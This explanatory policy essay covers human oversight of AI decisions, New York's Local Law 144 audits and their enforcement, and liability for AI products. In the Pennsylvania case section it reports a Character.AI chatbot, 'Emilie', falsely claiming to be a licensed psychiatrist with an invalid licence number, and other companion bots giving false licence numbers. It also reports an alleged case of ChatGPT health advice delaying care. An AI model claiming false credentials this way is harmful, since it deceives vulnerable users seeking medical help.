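Lawmakers often justify human oversight as a protection against biased software. The European Commission's research centre tested whether it works in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had done in an arithmetic test or a repayment game.

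One group of professionals decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and another from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians.

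Participants did not follow either system very closely, so automation bias is a poor explanation. Even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and using it did not remove their bias by nationality. In later interviews, participants described their job as representing their employer and were mostly unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They had the authority to overrule the software but did not see fairness as a reason to do so.

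Other results are mixed. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring study in which people chose evenly across racial groups without AI, but picked a race-biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that the candidates recruiters picked from an AI's recommendations scored 0.791 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, while the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand scored 0.813. The fairest selections came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then searched by hand, and over the whole process AI and recruiter together did better than recruiters alone.

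*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a possible remedy. In its parole experiment, explanations about the fairness of the AI's advice led to fairer decisions. The researchers simulated both the advice and the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real system could produce explanations that work as well.

### When review makes the result worse

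Overruling the AI is only useful if the reviewer overrules the right cases. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors left after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer added:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If an AI makes 1,000 decisions and is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 50 errors. A human reviewer who catches 30% of them corrects 15 and leaves 35. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 errors. The total is then 54, so the review has raised the error rate from 5% to 5.4%.

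| AI's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 2% | 15.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.7% |

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In the example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 38% of the errors, or wrongly overturn fewer than about 1.6% of the correct outputs. In the last row, the AI errs in only 1% of cases, so a reviewer who overturns 2% of its correct outputs would increase errors even by catching every mistake. A law requiring human review can therefore reduce errors when a system is poor but increase them as the system improves, unless the reviewers improve too.

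The formula counts all errors equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. If the reviewer sees only denials, overturning a correct one costs the insurer some money, while overturning a wrong one may get a patient a scan that finds a tumour. A state could reasonably accept several correct denials being overturned to prevent one wrong denial from standing. Reviewing only denials also reduces the workload. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions are denials, the two reviewers have 9.6 minutes for each.

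### Reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept these calculations and still want a person involved. A patient in Arizona who receives a denial can find out which doctor made it, read the reasons and appeal. The doctor, unlike software, can lose a licence. A person can also hear facts that aren't on a form, such as that an applicant missed payments during a month in hospital. And people may accept a decision from a judge that they would reject from a machine, even when the machine makes fewer mistakes.

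Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) offers some evidence for this last point. It describes an experiment in which adding a human monitor to a fully automated process made people more willing to use the process but made the decisions less accurate.

That is close to Green's complaint about cover. The argument from accountability has the same weakness when an employer sets the caseload, because a doctor with 57.6 seconds per file takes the blame for errors that no one could have caught in that time. The argument from appeal is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a careful first reviewer as long as someone reviews the case properly after a person objects.

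### Designs that improve review

The simplest improvement is to measure the reviewers. An insurer or regulator can secretly add cases with known answers to the reviewers' daily work, as Anthropic's vendor did with its dangerous command. The wrong outputs measure how many errors a reviewer catches, and the correct ones measure how many good decisions the reviewer wrongly changes, so *c* and *f* can be estimated instead of guessed. A reliable estimate needs many planted cases. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%, whereas 60 of 200 narrows the range to about 24% to 36%. The employer also has to keep planted denials from reaching real patients.

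A regulator could then enforce a result, such as a minimum share of planted errors caught, and leave the method to the company. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the research centre's experiment, also recommends clear guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases. Participants had asked for much the same because they rarely learned whether their decisions had been right.

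Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations can increase over-reliance, except where checking the AI's output is much easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, a quotation from the patient's record, with a link to the page, is much easier to check than a confident paragraph about medical necessity. Deciding first also protects against a change in how much evidence people require before acting. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), showing people a recommendation caused this change even though their accuracy stayed the same.

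A limit on caseload is cruder but easier to inspect. An authority that requires ten minutes per denial can compare the number of denials with the hours on the payroll, without reviewing individual cases. Such a limit would restrict AI's role more than any of the phrases about independent judgement, because it removes much of the saving that made automation attractive, and companies will object for that reason. A reviewer can still spend ten minutes on each file and agree with every recommendation, so a limit works best alongside planted tests.

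The law can also give people a right to a fresh decision by someone who has not seen the AI's output. Article 22 comes close, with its rights to human intervention and to contest the result, but it does not explicitly require the second person to start afresh. The workload stays manageable because a full review takes place only when somebody asks for one. However, the people who ask will tend to be those who understood the decision letter, knew their rights and were well enough to write back. The AI's decision stands for anyone who does not ask, such as a sick patient who gives up.

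## Finding and punishing breaches

Patients get a letter when an insurer denies a claim, but job applicants often hear nothing when software ranks them too low, so they have little reason to suspect that anyone broke a rule. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Two research teams and state auditors have since examined how employers and the city responded.

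### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's law on automated employment decision tools. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

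A bias audit compares how often a tool favours different groups. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer could report a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

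The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore run identical software, and the law would cover only the one whose recruiters give the score more weight than any other factor. Outsiders cannot see how recruiters weigh a score.

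### Why silence proves nothing

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as a job seeker might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. Across 391 employers, the researchers recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Results were similar among the 267 employers that had New York vacancies at the time, with 14 reports and 12 notices.

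These figures do not establish mass lawbreaking, although they look like it. An employer for which the students found no documents might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its recruiters do not rely on the score enough for the law to apply. It might still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping a finished audit private. It might also send notices only by email or post, or have put its documents where the students did not find them. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies.

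The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, to comply with the law. That is a change in what an employer deploys, but the only evidence for it is that employer's statement.

An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence against the employer, and so could any rejected applicant. In a companion study, several bias auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed its report before the students began searching, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

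The published reports were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 recorded ratios below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry told the companion study's researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Selective publication would explain the difference, but Wright and colleagues could not prove that it happened.

### What the published audits are worth

By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, but the law doesn't cover all such software, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

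In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%, which makes the figure look much worse than nine in 386.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall from 40 in 100 to 40 in 150, and their impact ratio from 0.8 to about 0.53. If the tool had advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on the published audits that gave enough detail, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they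 assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

The law allows audits to use test data when an employer has too few records of its own. In some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and those results show nothing about how the tool treats real people. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company can post an audit with little or no information about its own hiring.

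Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of these problems to breaches of the law. An employer can comply fully and still publish a nearly meaningless document. Stricter enforcement of the current rules would therefore produce more audits but might not make hiring fairer.

### How the city looked for breaches

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

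The choice of companies makes this result more worrying. As Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain, the 32 came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department had therefore examined companies that were at least trying to comply, while an employer that published nothing could not appear in the sample. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the law firms' accounts agree with theirs on the main findings.)

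For everyone else, the department relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The department received very few complaints and, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), did not check whether its system was capturing them. A working hotline would still help only applicants who know that software scored them and suspect that the employer owed them a notice.

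In her *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's then head had told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and described its method as an "education-first approach". The city had given the department no new resources for the law, but that explains only part of its record. The Comptroller found that, when judging potential violations, the department had neither used its enforcement workbook nor asked the city's technology office for available help.

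The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance because it rarely looked beyond complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had identified.

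The department may have had more power to look for breaches than it used. Wright and colleagues read Local Law 144 as giving it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given him more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division is meant to handle complex investigations that rely on data. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they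 use. These changes should make the department more likely to catch breaches, although no penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a breach with what it can expect to lose. If *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of a penalty and *F* its size, the breach pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

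Local Law 144 sets fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The text does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. If it means one tool, an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a full year ($1,500 × 365).

An illustrative figure for *p*, based on the Comptroller's review, is 1 in 17, or about 6%. This estimate is crude because the 17 problems were only potential violations, all at companies that had published something, and finding a problem is not the same as fining the company. The true chance was presumably lower for an employer that published nothing.

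With a 1 in 17 chance of being penalized, the expected penalty for a full year is at most about $32,000. If the department instead imposed the lowest daily fine for 30 days, the total would be $15,000 and the expected penalty less than $900. An employer facing a $20,000 audit would save money by ignoring the law in the second case but not in the first.

The audit fee may be the smaller part of the gain, though. If publishing a bad ratio adds a 5% chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case, not publishing it saves the employer an expected $100,000, more than three times the highest expected penalty.

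The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to 7% of it, or €700 million, for a prohibited practice. If the company gains €50 million from the practice, the expected fine exceeds the gain once the chance of that maximum fine passes about 7%.

| Case | Gain from the breach | Fine | Chance of a fine above which the breach stops paying |
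|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, highest rate for a year | $100,000 | $547,500 | 18% |
| Local Law 144, lowest rate for 30 days | $100,000 | $15,000 | None: it pays even if a fine is certain |
| AI Act, maximum for a prohibited practice | €50 million | €700 million | 7% |
| AI Act, a tenth of that maximum | €50 million | €70 million | 71% |

Even the EU's maximum fine of €700 million would not quite be enough at New York's illustrative detection rate of 1 in 17, because it would cost the company only about €41 million on average. A regulator can also impose less than the maximum. If the company expects a fine of a tenth of that amount, it has a financial reason to stop only if it thinks it is more likely than not to be fined.

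The calculation assumes that the company treats a small chance of a large loss like a certain loss of the same average size, keeps its gain after getting caught, and pays soon enough for the fine to matter. It also leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits and orders to stop, any of which may cost more than the fine. Cruise lost its Californian permits within weeks of a crash. Italy's block of ChatGPT led OpenAI to make changes within a month, whereas a court annulled the later €15 million fine. Many employers also obey laws without calculating. The formula is most useful for predicting how those that do calculate will behave, and a high maximum fine will not deter them unless they are likely to get caught.

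### Who is watching

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to fix the model or take it off the market. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first requests for information on 29 August.

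The Office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, but few companies build the most capable models. If the unit concentrated on a dozen of them, it would have three people for each. No city department could match that ratio across thousands of employers. New York's researchers had to rely on whatever employers chose to post, whereas the Office can question providers directly, and a provider that gives a misleading answer risks a fine for that alone.

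Most role restrictions in the Act concern particular uses, however, and national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing those. They enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, and will enforce the conditions on recruitment software. Every member state therefore needs officials who understand both AI and the workplaces where people use it. Many states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and slow national preparation was one reason the EU gave for postponing the high-risk duties. Even a potential fine of €700 million has little effect on a company in a country whose authority has no staff to investigate.

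The EU still has unusually strong enforcement powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined how places without a leading AI developer of their own govern general-purpose AI. Their sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law, and most of the rest were in guidance, strategies or bills that had not passed.

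Five of the nine bodies classed as dedicated AI regulators had no enforcement powers. All five are safety institutes, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, which governments set up mainly to study and test AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order a developer to repair a dangerous flaw. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions studied have a body that evaluates models, and only the EU's can act on what it finds.

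Schwab and colleagues found that 27 of 39 absolute bans named no way of detecting a breach. Conditional bans more often came with a supervisor, because legislators tend to place them in regulatory systems that already have one. The count of 27 somewhat overstates the weakness of absolute bans, because many of them are criminal laws, and a law against fraud does not usually specify how the police will find fraudsters. But secret assessment by an AI system may be harder to detect than fraud, because the person assessed may have no sign of it, such as the missing money that fraud victims often notice.

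These figures describe rules aimed at general-purpose AI. The sample leaves out the United States and China, along with many laws on AI in general, so 22% is not the share of role restrictions that bind anyone. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers but not its staff or budget. By that standard, New York's department would count as a regulator with enforcement powers.

Their study also shows that a rule can have force without being a statute. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the duties with the most practical force come from the central bank, which already supervises the firms they apply to. A bank has good reason to follow the guidance of the body that licenses it. This suggests that whoever already licenses a role, such as a medical board or a financial supervisor, should enforce restrictions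 on it, rather than a consumer agency that says it lacks expertise in AI.

### Can better enforcement rescue the rule?

About one employer in twenty visibly followed Local Law 144, a figure that sceptics can cite. The law's defenders can reply that the city barely tried to enforce it, and the Comptroller's review partly supports them. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems where the department had found one, by reading the same companies' audits more carefully. This took no new law or technology, and a better-staffed department could do it every year.

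More staff would not solve null compliance, though. Inspectors could read every published audit and still not know which of the other employers should have published one, because the city's rules make coverage depend on how much weight recruiters give a score. California's driving permits do not have this problem, since a car with nobody at the wheel clearly needs one. New York's experience is therefore good evidence against letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them, but much weaker evidence against binding rules in general.

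Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A legislature could achieve much the same by presuming that such a tool is covered unless the employer proves otherwise. Either change would bring in some trivial software, such as a program that sorts applicants by years of experience. It would also remove the incentive for employers to give scores less weight in order to escape the law, which some people may value. But an employer that used a ranking tool and said nothing about it would then clearly be in breach, and the other remedies could be directed at that breach.

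A public register would make those breaches easier to spot. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit before they use a tool, and that the enforcing agency publish all audits in one place. Their team spent hundreds of hours searching for documents, some of which employers or auditors later overwrote at the same web address. The agency would need another source to find unregistered tools, such as the customer lists of companies that sell hiring software. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere, which is a reason to pass such a law at the state or national level.

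Inspections could supply the missing information, but they would be costly. Suppose the law covers 5,000 employers, each of which would gain $100,000 from a breach, and suppose an inspection always exposes the breach and leads to the maximum fine of $547,500. To make breaches unprofitable, the city would have to inspect just over 18% of the employers each year, or more than 900. If the maximum fine were ten times higher, just over 90 inspections would be enough. Higher fines can therefore reduce the number of inspectors needed, but only if officials are willing to impose them and courts are willing to uphold them.

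Recruiters know how much a score influences their decisions, which documents may not show. The city council has been considering ways to encourage people like them to come forward. CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reports that one of the bills includes a first-in-the-nation whistleblower programme. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, people who report breaches of city AI rules could receive 25% of whatever the city recovers. If the bill covered Local Law 144, the informant would receive $375 from a single $1,500 fine, hardly enough to risk a job for, but about $137,000 from a full year of fines at the maximum rate. The bills were still pending in October 2026. A separate proposal to protect whistleblowers covers reports of serious threats to public health or safety, which might not include biased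 hiring.

Connecticut is trying to make testing less risky for honest employers. From October 2027, its SB5 will require employers to tell applicants about automated tools that substantially influence a decision. The law does not require bias audits, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, Washington Legal Foundation notes. An employer that tests its tool and fixes the problems it finds could therefore improve its position in court. In New York, by contrast, a published audit can become evidence against the company that paid for it. The weakness of Connecticut's approach is that employers can choose not to test.

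## Using older law and liability

New York City's rule on hiring tools had problems partly because each employer could decide whether the rule covered its software. Older laws often avoid that question. Pennsylvania forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine, and its law does not define AI or list what a chatbot may do. If duties like this one apply to whoever performs the role, a system that can fill many roles is already subject to the laws that govern each of them, and legislatures do not have to foresee what users will ask for.

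This is probably the defenders' best reply to the argument from the range of uses. Lawyers writing on Mondaq even conclude that health care has no regulatory gap despite the lack of an AI statute. A Pennsylvania court now has to decide whether that holds in a fairly simple case.

### The psychiatrist called Emilie

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to ones made by others. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

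The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot, Emilie, mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It said that judging whether medication might help was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and held a Pennsylvania licence. The licence number it gave, PS306189, is not valid for practising medicine in the state. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

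The state is seeking an injunction rather than damages, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes in *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). Under the Medical Practice Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was injured. The board therefore alleges no harm and does not claim that Emilie's remarks about depression were clinically wrong.

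Character Technologies answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, it also argues that users who know a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument would be stronger against a patient seeking damages than against the board, which does not need to show that anybody relied on Emilie, only that the law forbids the chatbot's claim to be a licensed psychiatrist.

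The state's theory is that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor, so the court does not have to treat software as a person. The judges must decide whether a company "holds itself out" as a doctor when its software does. A clinic would have little defence if its receptionist falsely introduced himself as a psychiatrist, but a theatre would have an excellent one if an actor did so on stage. Emilie's description fits both comparisons, since "You are her patient" could open a consultation or a role-play. The licence number is harder to explain as role-play, because the investigator had asked about his home state, as a real patient might.

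The company can also point out that a user created Emilie. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and that protection may well cover the two-sentence description. The protection fits the licence number less well, because the company's own model generated that number.

A win for Pennsylvania might not extend much beyond cases like this one. The Act covers both people who claim to be doctors and people who do a doctor's work, and the board relies on the claim. Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, expect such claims to become rare, because companies have good reason to design chatbots that don't make them. The more common case is a chatbot that claims no licence but does something very like therapy. With a human, a court can look for outside signs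 of treatment, such as an appointment or a fee. A chatbot's subscription fee isn't a sign of treatment, because it is the same whether the customer wants help with despair or with homework.

The older law is vague too, because "practise" leaves much the same borderline cases unsettled as "improve" does in the Illinois therapy law. Courts have interpreted "practise" for generations, but in cases about people. Still, the older law covers the clear cases without new drafting.

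The case was still pending when Nath, Quinn and Humphries (2026) discussed it in *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* on 18 August, and there appears to have been no ruling on the injunction or the merits by early December. The company filed for bankruptcy in October. This halts most lawsuits against a company, but American law makes an exception for states enforcing public safety rules. If a buyer takes over the platform, Pennsylvania might still have to bring a new case against the new owner.

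Other companies were slow to comply. In June, a month after the suit, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* (White 2026) reported that characters on five other companion and role-play sites had given the news organisation Spotlight PA false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The Replika character first told the reporter to see a health care provider, and gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. Their providers may fear medical boards, or may have trained their models not to lie about credentials.

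### Other duties that follow the role

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, applied the general law against deceptive advertising to DoNotPay, a company that sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The commission's order, made final in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. DoNotPay could still generate legal documents, so the order, like Tennessee's therapy law, restricted what a company could claim about its AI without barring the AI from the role.

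Discrimination law may reach further. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through companies that used Workday's recruitment software, sued Workday itself over his rejections. Federal law binds employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was an agent, because employers had allegedly given it a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants. That theory would not cover a vendor whose spreadsheet merely carried out an employer's own sorting. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

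Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But the agency theory addresses two weaknesses of New York's Local Law 144. The theory covers the vendor as well as the employer, and because it depends on the job the employer delegated, it doesn't need a definition of an automated tool.

Florida's suit against OpenAI raises the opposite worry, that an old statute can be as overbroad as a new one if a court grants broad remedies. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the state's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that they had promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose medical conditions. In late September the attorney general asked for a temporary injunction. According to *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Blaze, the order would bar minors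 from ChatGPT, forbid humanlike language, and keep new models out of Florida until outsiders had approved their safeguards. The claim about diagnosis concerns one role, but the requested order would affect nearly everything ChatGPT does.

### From injury to payment

Pennsylvania wants to stop Emilie, but someone hurt by a chatbot usually wants money and has to prove more than the state does. *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* (Law360) describes a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. To collect damages, he has to get through five steps.

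1. *Duty.* OpenAI must have owed him care. A doctor plainly owes it to a patient, but courts have barely begun to say what a chatbot's provider owes a user who describes symptoms.
2. *Breach or defect.* He can argue that OpenAI was careless, or that ChatGPT was a defective product. Product liability can spare him from proving carelessness, but he still has to show what was wrong with the design or the warnings.
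3. *Causation.* He must show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without ChatGPT, and that earlier treatment would have helped.
4. *Damage.* An embolism clearly counts. A month of needless worry might not.
5. *Payer.* Somebody within the court's reach must have the money, and no valid contract term may cap the claim.

The second step became easier in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Conway allowed Garcia to treat Character.AI as a product where her claims concerned the app's design. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia's case, the judge also kept Google and the company's two founders in the suit, and found it sufficient to allege that Google had given significant help while knowing of the dangers. Google's presence in the suit mattered for the fifth step because Google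 can pay far more than a start-up can.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits from families in Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, so no jury ruled on these claims. The families had objected to the lack of verified age limits, warnings to parents and any procedure for a child who expressed suicidal intent, and to features that they said encouraged emotional dependency. Holland & Knight calls the settlements the first major resolutions of their kind.

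In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in 2026 it announced better crisis resources and closer monitoring of chats, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The 2025 change removed most of the companion role for teenagers that AB 1064 would have restricted in California. This is the clearest sign so far that lawsuits can change what a general conversational product does. However, the main change came before the settlements, while states were also investigating and legislatures were writing new laws, so the lawsuits may have been the deciding pressure or one of several.

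The change is also fragile. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a court notice in which a coalition of attorneys general pointed out that the limit works only for users the company correctly identifies as minors. The limit does not cover a feature called Stories, and a new owner could reverse it. A private settlement is less permanent than a statute unless its terms bind the product's next owner.

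### Europe's new product rules

The EU has put part of this into legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer is liable if the product lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect and this defect caused the harm. The directive also covers damage to private property and loss of data.

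Its rules on evidence may matter more than the new definition. Once claimants have presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer may rebut that presumption. For example, a user whom a chatbot had persuaded to stop taking insulin would not have to explain how the model works.

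The directive protects people less well in some AI roles than in others. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it offers nothing to a job applicant whom software wrongly ranked last or a tenant who lost a deposit after bad legal advice. It also exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of those gaps. The Commission put it forward in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant must therefore rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national rules on fault.

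### What insurers add

A manager can easily ignore a lawsuit that may come in five years, but an insurance premium is due every year. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $10 million judgment. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, and an insurer will charge more than that to cover its own costs. If a safeguard halves the risk, the expected loss falls by $25,000 a year. If the insurer lowers the premium by that amount, the clinic has a reason to buy the safeguard as long as it costs less than $25,000 a year, even if no regulator requires it.

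Insurers can also keep AI out of a role by refusing to cover its use there. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital that cannot insure a diagnostic chatbot may decide not to use it, even if no law forbids it. Unlike a legislature, an insurer does not have to explain its decision or consider the patients who would have benefited.

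AI liability insurance is hard to price because insurers have little claims history and providers change their models every few months. Losses may also occur together. If ten thousand clinics use the same model, one bad update could injure patients in all of them in the same week, whereas ten thousand doctors rarely make the same mistake at once. Insurance also only works for companies that buy it, and neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires AI providers to do so.

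### Where liability fails

Causation may be the biggest obstacle, because in most civil cases a claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people in some group would attempt suicide in a given year, and that using a certain chatbot raises the number to 14. The chatbot caused four of the attempts, but nobody can tell which four, so the chance that it caused any particular one is 4 in 14, or about 29%. On those statistics alone, all 14 families would lose and the provider would pay nothing. If the number rose to 25 instead, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 families could win, including the 10 whose relatives would have attempted suicide anyway.

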